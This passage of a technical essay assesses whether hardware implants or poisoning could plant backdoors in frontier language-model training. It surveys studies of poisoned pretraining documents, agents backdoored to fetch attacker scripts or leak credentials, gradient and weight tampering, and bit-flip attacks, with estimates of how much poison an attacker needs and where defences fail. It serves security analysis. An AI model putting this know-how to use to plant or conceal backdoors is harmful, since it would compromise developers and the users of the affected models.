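The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the text that the largest models read. For the assumed frontier run of 100 trillion tokens, the share would be

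$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{10^{14}} = 4.2\times10^{-9}$$

or about one token in 240 million. At four bytes per token, the poison takes up 1.7 megabytes, less than many phone photos, while the whole dataset takes up 400 terabytes. If an implant spread the documents evenly over two million steps, it would insert one every 8,000 steps, or about every eleven hours.

This extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Their largest dataset was about 43 times the size of their smallest, and the assumed frontier dataset is 385 times larger than that largest one. With eleven hours between poisoned documents, the model might also lose the effect of each one before the next arrives. But for a behaviour this simple, the volume of poison is not the obstacle. Even if a frontier run needed a thousand times as much, the total would be only 1.7 gigabytes, or 0.00042% of the text.

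This doesn't show that an attacker could plant a useful behaviour in a frontier model with 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the tested behaviour was producing gibberish, not stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

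Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem is getting text into the dataset at all, not the exact number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. A hardware implant could make it easier to get the text in.

### Behaviours that are more useful than gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. When an agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and any file path containing "anthropic" in the other.

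The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt included the malicious command. The largest agent scored 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. This is a generous measure. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of including the command, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927$$

gives $p \approx 0.08$, so the score is compatible with a success rate of only 8% per attempt. An attacker may not mind, since a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times.

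The poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. With 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command sometimes. The studies used different measures, and only Hu and colleagues put all their models through post-training before the final test, so the ratio of 240 doesn't measure how much more poison a harder behaviour needs. But it does show that the 250-document result is a poor basis for estimating that amount.

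For a frontier run, a lot depends on whether the attacker needs the same amount of poison or the same share:

| Poison | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens | Size at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gibberish documents (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 0.00000042% | 1.7 MB |
| Malicious command, same amount of poison (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 0.0001% | 400 MB |
| Malicious command, same share of poison (Hu and colleagues) | 100 billion | 0.1% | 400 GB |

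Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their main comparison cannot settle this. With the same poison, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. This suggests a larger model would not need more poison, although a frontier model would also train on far more clean text.

Even 400 megabytes is a lot to hide in a small component. Storing one short document and repeating it might not work instead, because Hu and colleagues varied their poison, covering 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

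Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to leak users' credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

Near the threshold, success depended largely on luck. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who controls the training can test the model and try again, but the makers of an implant behind an air gap get one attempt and cannot see the result. They would therefore want to alter far more text than the minimum.

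Too much poison can make a model misbehave without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, 20 of the 27 models that learned the backdoor leaked credentials on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. The benign examples in *SilentCall* were copies of the poisoned ones with an earlier date and without the leak, so the model could see exactly what the trigger changed. In pretraining, clean text would vastly outnumber the poison, but it might not include such closely matched examples.

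Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model identify the trigger as the relevant feature. A developer therefore can't count on clean data to dilute an attack, though the implant's makers would have to supply the matching clean examples themselves to count on this effect.

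### Encryption, hashes, shuffling and tokenisation

Some of the processing that developers do before data reaches a training chip would hinder an implant. Encrypted text looks like random numbers to any component without the key, so a component that handles only encrypted text cannot insert a chosen sentence. But training on encrypted text is impractical at this scale, so some component has to decrypt it first, and the components after that handle readable data.

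A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing hashes would expose a substitution made before the comparison, but not one made afterwards. Encryption and hashing therefore reduce the number of places where an implant could work, but don't eliminate them all.

Shuffling offers little protection against substituted text, because Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both placed their poison at random positions anyway.

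Tokenisation is a bigger difficulty for the attacker. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the tokeniser, the model's design or the training recipe. That attacker didn't need to know the tokeniser, because the developer's software would convert the poisoned text along with everything else. After that conversion, the text is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the developer's vocabulary. The number for "river" in one vocabulary might stand for part of a Thai word in another, so a message encoded with the wrong vocabulary turns into nonsense. That would be fine for the gibberish half of a document like those of Souly and colleagues, but the trigger would also turn into some other string, and the attacker might not know which.

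An implant that acts early in the data's path therefore faces more checks, while one that acts late depends on its makers having predicted the developer's data format. Even a late substitution produces gradients that don't match the stored text, and rerunning the computation on independent hardware could reveal the mismatch.

The attacker could instead poison public web pages, which is easier. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an outsider could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If poisoned pages get through the developer's filters, the attacker has little reason to spend years placing an implant to insert the same text, so the hardware route makes most sense against a developer whose filters work.

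### Influencing the model with clean examples

An attacker might also try to influence a model without altering any text, by controlling which examples it reads and when. A check on each document would then find nothing wrong. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, made this work on small models by exploiting the fact that quite different batches can have similar gradients. They started with a poisoned batch $\hat X$ and looked for a batch $X$ of clean examples that would minimise

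$$\lVert \nabla L(w;\hat X) - \nabla L(w;X)\rVert$$

In practice, they drew 300 random batches and used the closest match. This gave the model roughly the update that the poison would have caused, without training it on the poison.

The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The goal was to make the model assign any image with a flag-like pattern to a class the attacker chose. A normal model did so about 10% of the time, and one trained on openly poisoned images did so more than 99% of the time. With clean images and direct access to the model, the attack reached 91% with batches of 32 images and 69% with batches of 128. Without access to the model, it reached between 49% and 68%. A weaker trigger made of white lines never got above 34%, even with access.

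The attack planted these backdoors by repeating some images and leaving others out, as well as changing the order, so a developer who counted how often each image appeared could notice. Changing the order alone damaged the models instead. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points, and regrouping the images into new batches lowered it almost to the level of guessing. On a small classifier of news articles, rearranging whole batches made almost no difference. A more recent ordering attack in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also caused only a modest drop in accuracy, and the model kept learning.

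The backdoor attack looks very hard to scale to a frontier run, partly because the batches are so large. Gradients averaged over large random batches resemble each other, so fewer of them point in an unusual direction. When Shumailov and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in the news classifier, the success rate fell from 69% with batches of 32 articles to 36% with 64 and 5% with 128. A frontier batch of 50 million tokens would contain thousands of documents.

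Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets help the attacker by providing more examples to choose from. This is true, but the benefit grows slowly. If the gradients of random batches pointed in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the best match among $n$ batches would have a cosine similarity with the target (1 for the same direction, 0 for an unrelated one) of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

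Doubling the similarity would then require raising $n$ to the fourth power, from 300 batches to about 8 billion. Real gradients share a lot of structure, so $d$ is much smaller than the number of weights, but blind search would still improve very slowly.

Some targets may be impossible to reach. If every clean example moves one weight exactly twice as far as another, no choice of clean examples will move the two equally. Shumailov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the gradients of the clean data vary in every direction. That assumption cannot strictly hold when a model has more weights than training examples, as theirs did. Their attack still worked because a rough match to the target was enough for a simple image trigger. Nobody knows whether it would be enough for a complex behaviour in a language model.

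The search also takes a lot of computation and an up-to-date copy of the model. In the earlier frontier example, one training step takes about $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations. Calculating the gradients of 300 full batches would take 300 times as many, or about 14 years on a single chip. An implant could limit its search to the examples on its own machine, but then it would control only a tiny part of each batch.

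Shumailov and colleagues also tested a version of the attack without access to the model, in which they trained a second model on the same data and used its gradients as a guide. This was easy with small image classifiers, but in a frontier cluster the implant would have to train a useful imitation of a far larger model without anyone noticing the extra computation. The attack on CIFAR-10 also began after the model had gone through the training images ten times. An implant would have much less chance to learn what examples are available if a language model read most of its text only once, as Hu and colleagues' models did.

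Forethought suggests researching a more ambitious version. An attacker with access to the weights partway through training could fine-tune a copy to be secretly loyal, calculate how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking text whose gradients would produce that difference. Forethought does not claim that anyone has done this. An implant would need access to the current weights, a lot of computing power and a large supply of text. With that much access, it might be simpler to change the gradients or weights directly.

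## Planting a behaviour by changing gradients or weights

An implant could leave the training text alone and change the numbers that the chips compute from it. A deliberate change, unlike the accidental errors of worn-out circuits, might teach the model a particular behaviour. But the attacker could no longer rely on ordinary training to work out how to change each weight, and would have to get that information from somewhere else.

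### What a backdoor looks like in the weights

A single layer is enough to show the problem. The layer multiplies a list of input numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$. Suppose the attacker wants the layer's output to change by $\Delta y$ whenever the trigger appears and produces the input $x$. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\Delta y\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^{2}}$$

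This is a standard result for one linear layer, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* derives minimal changes for deep networks. Each weight connects one input to one output and must change in proportion to both the input's strength and the desired change in the output, so almost every weight in the layer changes a little. For a different input $x'$, the output changes by $\Delta y\,(x^{\top}x')/\lVert x\rVert^{2}$, which is close to zero if $x'$ has little in common with $x$. The layer then behaves normally without the trigger, as a backdoor requires.

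The individual changes can be tiny if their signs are right. In a layer with 10,000 inputs of equal strength, changing every weight by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction moves an output 10,000 times as far as changing one weight by $\varepsilon$. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the output moves only about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ times as far. Random changes also disturb the output about equally for all model inputs, so they add noise without adding a backdoor.

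The signs depend on $x$, which is the earlier layers' output for the trigger, so the right change shifts whenever training updates those layers. It also differs from run to run. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the neurons in a fully connected layer are interchangeable before training. The random starting weights help determine each neuron's role, so two runs can learn the same thing but store it in different places. A change that plants a backdoor in one of these runs would be close to random noise in the other.

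Finished models are an exception. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, shows that flipping a single bit can plant a backdoor in an image classifier. In a talk on the attack, Li describes choosing which weight to change, then fitting a trigger to it, which requires knowing the finished weights.

### One altered machine among a thousand

If an implant shifts the gradient of one of 1,000 groups of machines by $d$, averaging reduces the shift to $d/1{,}000$. To move the average by $d$, the implant has to shift its group's gradient by $1{,}000\,d$. Even if $d$ is only 1% as long as the true gradient, that larger shift is ten times as long as the true gradient, which makes the group an outlier.

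A shift that stays within the normal variation among healthy groups is harder to notice. Let $\sigma$ be the typical distance between one healthy group's gradient and the true gradient. If the implant adds a shift of length $\sigma$ to one group's gradient, the average over 1,000 groups moves by $\sigma/1{,}000$. Chance moves that average by about $\sigma/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or $\sigma/32$, so in any one step the tampering is about 1/32 the size of the noise.

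Averaging gives this protection only against tampering that happens before the gradients are combined. Some component has to combine them, and a shift of $d$ in the combined result reaches the weights undiluted. As with matching faults, averaging also does little against identical implants in most of the groups if they all shift the gradients in the same direction.

### How small errors add up

A shift that is negligible in one step may not be negligible after two million. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps $T$. A constant error grows in proportion to $T$. If every error has length $s$, then after two million steps

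$$\text{independent errors: } s\sqrt{T}\approx 1{,}400\,s \qquad\qquad \text{constant error: } sT = 2{,}000{,}000\,s$$

Averaging alone does not stop an attacker who can apply the same shift at every step, because the shift accumulates. Even after a thousandfold dilution, a constant shift of $d$ adds up to $2{,}000\,d$ over the run (before multiplying by the step size). With $M$ groups, a constant shift of length $\sigma$ in one group adds up to $T\sigma/M$ after $T$ steps, while the noise in the average adds up to about $\sigma\sqrt{T/M}$. With 1,000 groups, the two are equal after 1,000 steps, and by the end of the run the shift is about 45 times larger.

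These figures assume plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and they assume that training does not push back. In practice it often does. If the loss curves upwards with curvature $h$ along the biased direction, moving the weights a distance $u$ creates an opposing gradient of $hu$. With a constant bias $b$,

$$u_{t+1}=u_t-\eta\,(h u_t+b)$$

and the weights settle at $u=-b/h$ instead of drifting forever. Where the curvature is close to zero, nothing pushes back and the drift continues. Unfortunately for the defender, a backdoor with a rare trigger may lie in such a direction.

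Gradient clipping does little against a small bias because, when it acts, it shrinks the bias and the true gradient by the same factor. But it limits how fast an attacker can move the weights. Under the simple update rule, each step moves them by at most $\eta\tau$, where $\tau$ is the clipping threshold, so moving them a distance $D$ takes at least $D/(\eta\tau)$ steps.

Adaptive optimisers can help the attacker. Most developers of large language models use one, such as Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a weight's ordinary gradient fluctuates around zero with typical size $r$ and an implant adds a constant $b$, the weight moves each step by about

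$$\eta\,\frac{b}{\sqrt{r^{2}+b^{2}}}$$

When $b$ is much smaller than $r$, this is roughly $\eta b/r$, and a thousandfold dilution still makes the movement a thousand times smaller. But if the weight receives almost no ordinary gradient, it moves by nearly $\eta$ per step however small $b$ is, so dilution hardly reduces the movement. These optimisers commonly add a small constant to the denominator and shrink all weights slightly at each step, both of which limit the effect.

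A constant bias only plants a chosen behaviour if it points in the right direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of $N$ weights typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or one in 2.2 million for the 5 trillion weights of the earlier example. A shift that adds up to $2{,}000\,d$ in an unrelated direction would therefore move the weights less than $0.001\,d$ in the direction the attacker wants. This estimate exaggerates the difficulty, because real gradients are less random than it assumes. Still, an implant's makers would find it far easier to keep a bias constant than to aim it.

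### Letting training find the direction

Some attackers avoid having to aim their errors by introducing them only when the model processes certain inputs. Breier and colleagues did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits, the largest of which had only about 100,000 weights. They picked a target digit, such as 8, and forced some of the neurons in one layer to output zero for half of the training images of that digit. The network learned to associate those zero outputs with the target digit. The researchers then altered unrelated icons to make the same neurons output zero, and the network labelled many of the resulting images as the target digit.

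When at least 25 of the layer's 128 neurons were affected, 60% to 100% of these images fooled the network. Its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a clean network. However, the researchers tested only 12 images per network. Clean networks also tended to agree on a label for such images, though with low confidence, so the infected networks' high confidence is better evidence of a backdoor than the labels alone.

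The attack required a lot of access. The attacker had to watch the training images to know when to cause an error, and later had to recover the weights leading into the affected neurons to calculate the fooling images. Breier and colleagues simulated the errors in software. They acknowledge that retraining the network without errors would remove the attacker's control.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to three image classifiers with roughly 8 to 144 million weights, again in simulation. It introduced errors only while fine-tuning models that had already been trained. The best success rates for the three models were 98.3%, 97.9% and 88.9%, with little loss of accuracy. But errors in an early layer of the largest model worked only 6.9% of the time. In the model with the 88.9% rate, none of the successful images got the target label with more than 10%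 confidence.

It is also unclear how much the tampering contributed. Anyone with access to a classifier can often find small changes to an image that fool it, even if nobody tampered with its training. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues list an attack of this sort that succeeds more than 99% of the time on the same three models. Their own tampering attack needs fewer queries and no training data, so the tampering makes an existing vulnerability easier to exploit.

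*DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) uses temporary faults in stored weights to leave a persistent backdoor. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues put its success rate at about 97% on two image classifiers when the attacker has 5% of the training data.

Much of the problem for an implant is recognising the right moment to act, which would be harder in a language-model cluster than with digit images. Digit images come with labels, so whether an 8 is passing through is a simple fact about the current input. Text has no such labels, and deep inside the model it is represented as lists of numbers whose meaning keeps changing during training.

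Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, come closest to an attacker behind an air gap. Their attacker hides malicious code in the part of the training software that computes the loss. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs, but never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. While the model trains, the code makes altered copies of the current examples, gives them the labels the attacker wants, and mixes their loss into the real one:

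$$\ell = \alpha_0\,L(w;x)+\alpha_1\,L(w;x^{*})$$

where $x^{*}$ is an altered copy of the example $x$. The gradient of this mixture is the clean gradient plus the gradient of a poisoned example, each with its own coefficient. The code is therefore poisoning the model without touching the stored data. Because it uses the model's current weights, the gradient points the right way at every step, even though the attacker knew none of those weights in advance.

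It worked well on small models. ResNet18, an image classifier with roughly 12 million weights, learned to label any image containing a certain pixel pattern as a hen. It did so 99% of the time and was as accurate as before on normal images. A text model with 82 million weights learned to rate film reviews as positive if they mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. It rated 98% of such reviews as positive, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A model built to count faces learned a harder task, identifying four people, with 62% accuracy.

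Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that the attacker can't choose the coefficients in advance, because the right balance depends on the model and the data. Their code therefore recalculates the coefficients during training, but their results suggest that this matters less than their argument implies. In one test, a model that read two-digit numbers also learned to add the digits when it saw one trigger and multiply them when it saw another. Equal fixed coefficients gave 94.0% accuracy on multiplication and 93.1% on addition, compared with 95.5% and 95.2% for recalculated ones, and lowered normal accuracy by about 1.6 points. An attacker could accept those losses, though fixed coefficients might work less well for a complex behaviour in a language model.

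Hardware would have much more trouble doing the same thing. The malicious code can access the model, the examples and the labels by name, whereas a chip receives a stream of multiplications with nothing to mark which numbers are labels and which belong to weights. The altered examples also need their own passes through the model, which take time and memory. In the frontier example, a single chip holds a small part of the model at most, so an implant would need many other chips to take part in even one such pass.

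### Malicious participants and robust averaging

The best evidence on how one compromised machine can affect an average of many machines' updates comes from federated learning. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server, which averages them. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues first had a malicious participant train on backdoored data and submit its update like the others. Averaging cancelled most of that update, and the shared model soon lost the rest.

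They then had the participant exaggerate its change. If $G$ is the current shared model and the server divides the sum of the changes by $K$, a participant who wants the shared model to become $X$ can submit

$$G+K\,(X-G)$$

After the division, the shared model is close to $X$, provided the honest changes roughly cancel out. With $K=100$, one submission in one round was enough to make the backdoor work almost every time the trigger appeared. The researchers tested an image classifier with 2.7 million weights and a word predictor with 10 million. In repeated attacks on the word predictor, eight malicious users out of about 80,000 were enough for 50% success. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes the same dilution and how an attacker exaggerates its changes to counter it.

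An implant could not easily copy this attack. The malicious participant has the whole current model, so it can train a backdoored version and calculate precisely what change to make. It can also replace the entire model in one round of federated learning, whereas one clipped training step in a cluster changes the model only slightly.

Several groups have proposed replacing the plain average with a robust one. A server can take the median of each entry, so that a few extreme values have little influence. It can also use Krum, which keeps only the submission closest to its neighbours, or limit the length of each submission. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found problems with all three. Krum made the attack easier, because a backdoored model that stayed close to the current one was likely to be selected. The median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.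 With length limits and random noise combined, the attack still worked if at least 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round were malicious, and stricter limits hurt the model.

These objections are weaker in a data centre. They rest mostly on phone users having very different data, which means an unusual submission may come from an honest user. In a cluster, all the groups draw from the same shuffled dataset, so healthy gradients differ only by chance. The developer also has no privacy reason to avoid inspecting the gradients.

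The volume of data is a more serious obstacle. In the frontier example, one group's gradient takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Comparing every entry from 1,000 groups would mean handling 10 petabytes in each five-second step. Ordinary averaging is less demanding because machines can add gradients together along the way without collecting them all. A developer could compare something smaller, such as the gradients' lengths, but would then miss a shift that changes only the direction.

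Even a full comparison can fail if it treats each step separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) covers attackers who hide small changes within the normal variation of healthy gradients and let them accumulate, much like the constant shift calculated above. It proposes tracking each machine over many rounds, because a constant bias stands out once the noise averages out. This works only if the dishonest machines stay the same from round to round. An implant that stays in one machine meets that condition, so applying the same bias every round makes it easier to find as well as more effective.

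### Malicious machines in language-model training

Newer work covers language models that strangers train together over the internet. The closest case is *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* by Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights on conversations about finance. They split the model's 16 layers into four consecutive stages on different machines and made the second machine malicious. This machine received only the numbers passing between layers, not the text, so it couldn't poison the data.

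Before the fine-tuning began, the researchers took the same public model and trained only its second stage to comply with dangerous requests when the prompt contained a trigger word. They recorded how that stage's weights changed, and during the real fine-tuning the malicious machine added this difference to its own weights in small steps. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests, compared with about 20% for a model they fine-tuned without the attack. The loss on the finance data barely changed. After a further round of safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time, but it did not survive when the change was added all at once.

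This is the strongest evidence that a change calculated in advance can plant a harmful behaviour in a language model. It also shows that the prepared change can still work after the weights have moved somewhat. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its starting point, so a direction that was right at the start stays roughly right.

Ersoy and colleagues state that their attacker needs the original model and the exact division of its layers. They suggest preparing a separate change for each possible division if the attacker doesn't know which one the developers will use. An attacker can't do the same for an unknown original model. A frontier developer starts pretraining from random weights and post-training from a private model, and neither exists when the implant is built. The change in the paper covered about 240 million weights, or nearly half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Size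 would be another obstacle at the frontier, because a change to a quarter of a model with 5 trillion weights would take 2.5 terabytes, although compression might make it much smaller.

The malicious machine's stage also had no other copies to dilute its changes. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) does involve averaging. Each participant in a network trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, and averages it only with its neighbours' adapters. One participant who poisoned its adapter made its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger in 48% to 63% of cases on average. The proposed defence cut the rate to at most 2.2% by having neighbours test how each adapter behaves and vote on whether to accept it. This defence would be hard to use in a frontier cluster, because a gradient from a single step changes the model's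 behaviour too little to test.

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study training without averaging, where trainers take turns updating one model. Honest turns gradually remove a backdoor. The researchers assume that planting one takes a certain number of malicious turns, and calculate how long an attacker would have to wait to get that many.

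How long the attack takes depends almost entirely on whether honest turns erase the attacker's partial progress. Suppose the attacker gets a random 1% of the turns and needs ten. If progress survives the honest turns, this takes $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$ turns on average. If every honest turn resets it, the attacker needs ten turns in a row, which takes about $10^{20}$ turns. Poisoning experiments suggest that simple triggers are closer to the first case, since a few hundred documents scattered through billions of clean tokens were enough to plant them. However, those documents produced correctly aimed gradients each time, and a badly aimed change makes no progress that could survive.

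Seddik and colleagues report that checking a random 10% of the steps and giving fewer turns to trainers caught cheating strongly suppressed the backdoor. Their malicious trainers had the same information as the honest ones, including the current model and the data, whereas an implant would have much less.

### Editing or replacing a checkpoint

An attacker who edits a saved checkpoint avoids most of the difficulties of changing gradients. Averaging doesn't dilute the edit, clipping doesn't limit it, and the attacker can change any weight by any amount. For small models, the attacker may not even need training data. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) includes a method that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by editing its stored weights directly, without retraining. This method had a success rate of 99.2%, though the trigger was a fault in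 the device running the model.

Research on editing weights has mostly looked at models after release. One reason, given by Qi (2022) in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, is that experts usually produce models in well-protected environments, while ordinary users run them on far less secure devices. The results therefore come from attackers who could study a finished model before deciding what to change.

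Hardware alone could corrupt a checkpoint, since a storage device can return different data from what it received. Replacing the checkpoint with a chosen model would be much harder. The implant would need to contain a complete substitute, and 5 trillion weights take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each, not counting the optimiser's state. The implant's makers would also need to have trained a comparable frontier model of the same design before the developer did, and any state that could do that would have easier ways to compete. The substitute would have to match the real model's loss and test scores, or engineers would notice a sudden change when they reloaded the checkpoint.

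Editing requires less storage, but the edit has to fit weights that nobody outside the cluster has seen. An implant that computed the edit itself would need to read the checkpoint, identify which numbers belong to which layer, and fine-tune a copy. Fine-tuning on 100 million poisoned tokens, the amount in one of the pretraining experiments, would take about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, or 35 days on one chip. The weights alone would fill the memory of more than 30 chips, at 0.3 terabytes each. The work would take under an hour if spread over 1,000 chips, but the implant would then be running its own training job on the developer's cluster.

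The encryption and hash checks that hinder tampering with training text would also hinder edits to a stored checkpoint. An altered checkpoint affects the model only if someone loads it, either after a failure or when moving the model to the next stage. Otherwise, the chips keep using the weights in their own memory.

An insider or an intruder with software access faces fewer of these problems. Either can look up the file format, copy the current weights, test an edit before installing it and possibly update the recorded hash. A hardware implant could help an intruder get that access on a connected network, but not on an air-gapped one. There the implant would have to carry out these steps unaided, and none of these experiments demonstrates hardware doing that.

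## Hardware backdoors that act when a finished model runs

Researchers have built working hardware backdoors, some of them on real chips. Apart from a few simulations, such as Breier and colleagues' work on digit classifiers, these backdoors attack inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. This makes them weaker evidence that an implant could corrupt a training run, because a model is much easier to attack once its weights have stopped changing.

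### Replacing weights inside a chip

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues came closest to the popular idea of an implant in *Evil from Within* (2023). They hid a circuit in a commercial design for an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running models. The circuit replaced a few weights of a traffic-sign classifier as they entered the chip. The classifier then mistook a stop sign with a certain pattern on it for a right-of-way sign. The copy of the model outside the chip stayed the same, so checking its hash would not have revealed the change.

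Replacing 30 weights made the trigger work 78% of the time, and replacing more raised this to 83% at most. Accuracy on normal signs stayed at about 94%, the same as the clean model's on that chip. The extra circuitry enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% and didn't slow it down. To calculate the replacements, the researchers needed the finished model and 30 photos of local stop signs, but none of the training data. They used a reconfigurable chip rather than manufacturing a malicious one, though they argue that the attack would also work on custom chips.

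For training, the order of events matters more than any of these numbers. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a model usually doesn't exist yet when a factory makes the accelerator that will run it. Their attacker therefore installs an inactive circuit, waits until someone deploys the chip, copies the model from the device, calculates replacement weights, and loads them into the circuit. They conclude that a widely usable attack of this kind has to be programmable after deployment. An air gap is meant to stop the attacker from copying the model or loading the replacement weights.

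The replacements still had a high success rate after the researchers fine-tuned the original model for up to 20 passes through a small dataset. But this was the same model with slightly different weights, whereas an implant's makers would have to prepare for a model that nobody had started training.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a newer trojan that also ran on a real board and left the model's weights unchanged. A counter activates it, regardless of what the input contains, and it lowered the model's accuracy. The paper leaves input-based triggers to future work.

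### Flipping bits in memory

Some attackers can change a model's weights without an implant. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses its own part of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold someone else's model. An implant could presumably cause the same flips, so research on Rowhammer helps show how few changes a backdoor needs.

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits. The trigger worked 92.7% of the time on real hardware, and accuracy on normal inputs fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. ResNet-50, a larger classifier, needed 1,475 flips out of 184 million bits, and its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.9%.

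Size doesn't seem to be the main reason for this increase. ResNet-18 has 40 times as many bits as ResNet-20, but attacking it on the same ten-class task took only ten times as many flips. Attacking ResNet-50, which has about twice as many bits as ResNet-18, took 15 times as many flips, but ResNet-50 sorts images into 1,000 classes. If attacks on models with harder tasks need more flips, these results are a poor guide to how many a frontier language model would need.

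An attacker must also be able to flip the chosen bits. In the memory that Tol and colleagues examined most closely, only about 0.036% of the cells would flip. An earlier method had a 95.4% success rate on ResNet-20 if every chosen bit could flip, but this dropped to 4.7% when they allowed only the flips that real memory could produce. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *ROBBIN* that the weak cells differ even between chips of the same model, and that hammering also flips unintended bits. They mapped each chip's weak cells and built the backdoor around them, which gave success rates close to 90% on three chips and kept accuracy above 83%. The makers of a malicious memory chip might avoid this difficulty by designing it to change whichever bits they liked, but they would still have to know which bits to change.

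Two papers apply bit flips to language models. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used fewer than 50 flips to make models give chosen wrong answers to chosen questions. One model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president, while its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small number of flips to shift the opinions of models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The attack needed no trigger, so it counts as steering: an altered model favoured Coca-Cola over Pepsi, or cast doubt on climate change, whenever the topic came up.

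Both groups found their bits by calculating gradients on the finished model. Yan and colleagues assume the attacker downloads the weights from a public platform, which is possible for open models but not for a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private. *Invisible Hands* (2025) claims to steer language models without knowing their weights, gradients or data, though its attacker does know the model's architecture.

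An attacker who only wants to cause damage may need less exact knowledge of the model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) takes bit positions chosen on a language model and, without a new search, flips the same positions in image-handling models that other developers had built from it. Accuracy fell by at least half in the tested cases. This is evidence that damage carries over between closely related models, but it doesn't show that a chosen behaviour would.

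Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, the chips that run large models, are at an earlier stage. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000 workstation card. They produced up to eight bit flips, and only where the memory happened to be weak, which is far short of 50 flips in chosen places. The flips cut the accuracy of some models by as much as 80%, but the researchers did not plant a backdoor.

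### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (June 2026) describes *HAMLOCK*, an attack that splits a backdoor between a model and its chip. The attacker adjusts at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. One small circuit on the chip detects those values, and another changes the model's final scores so that the attacker's chosen class scores highest.

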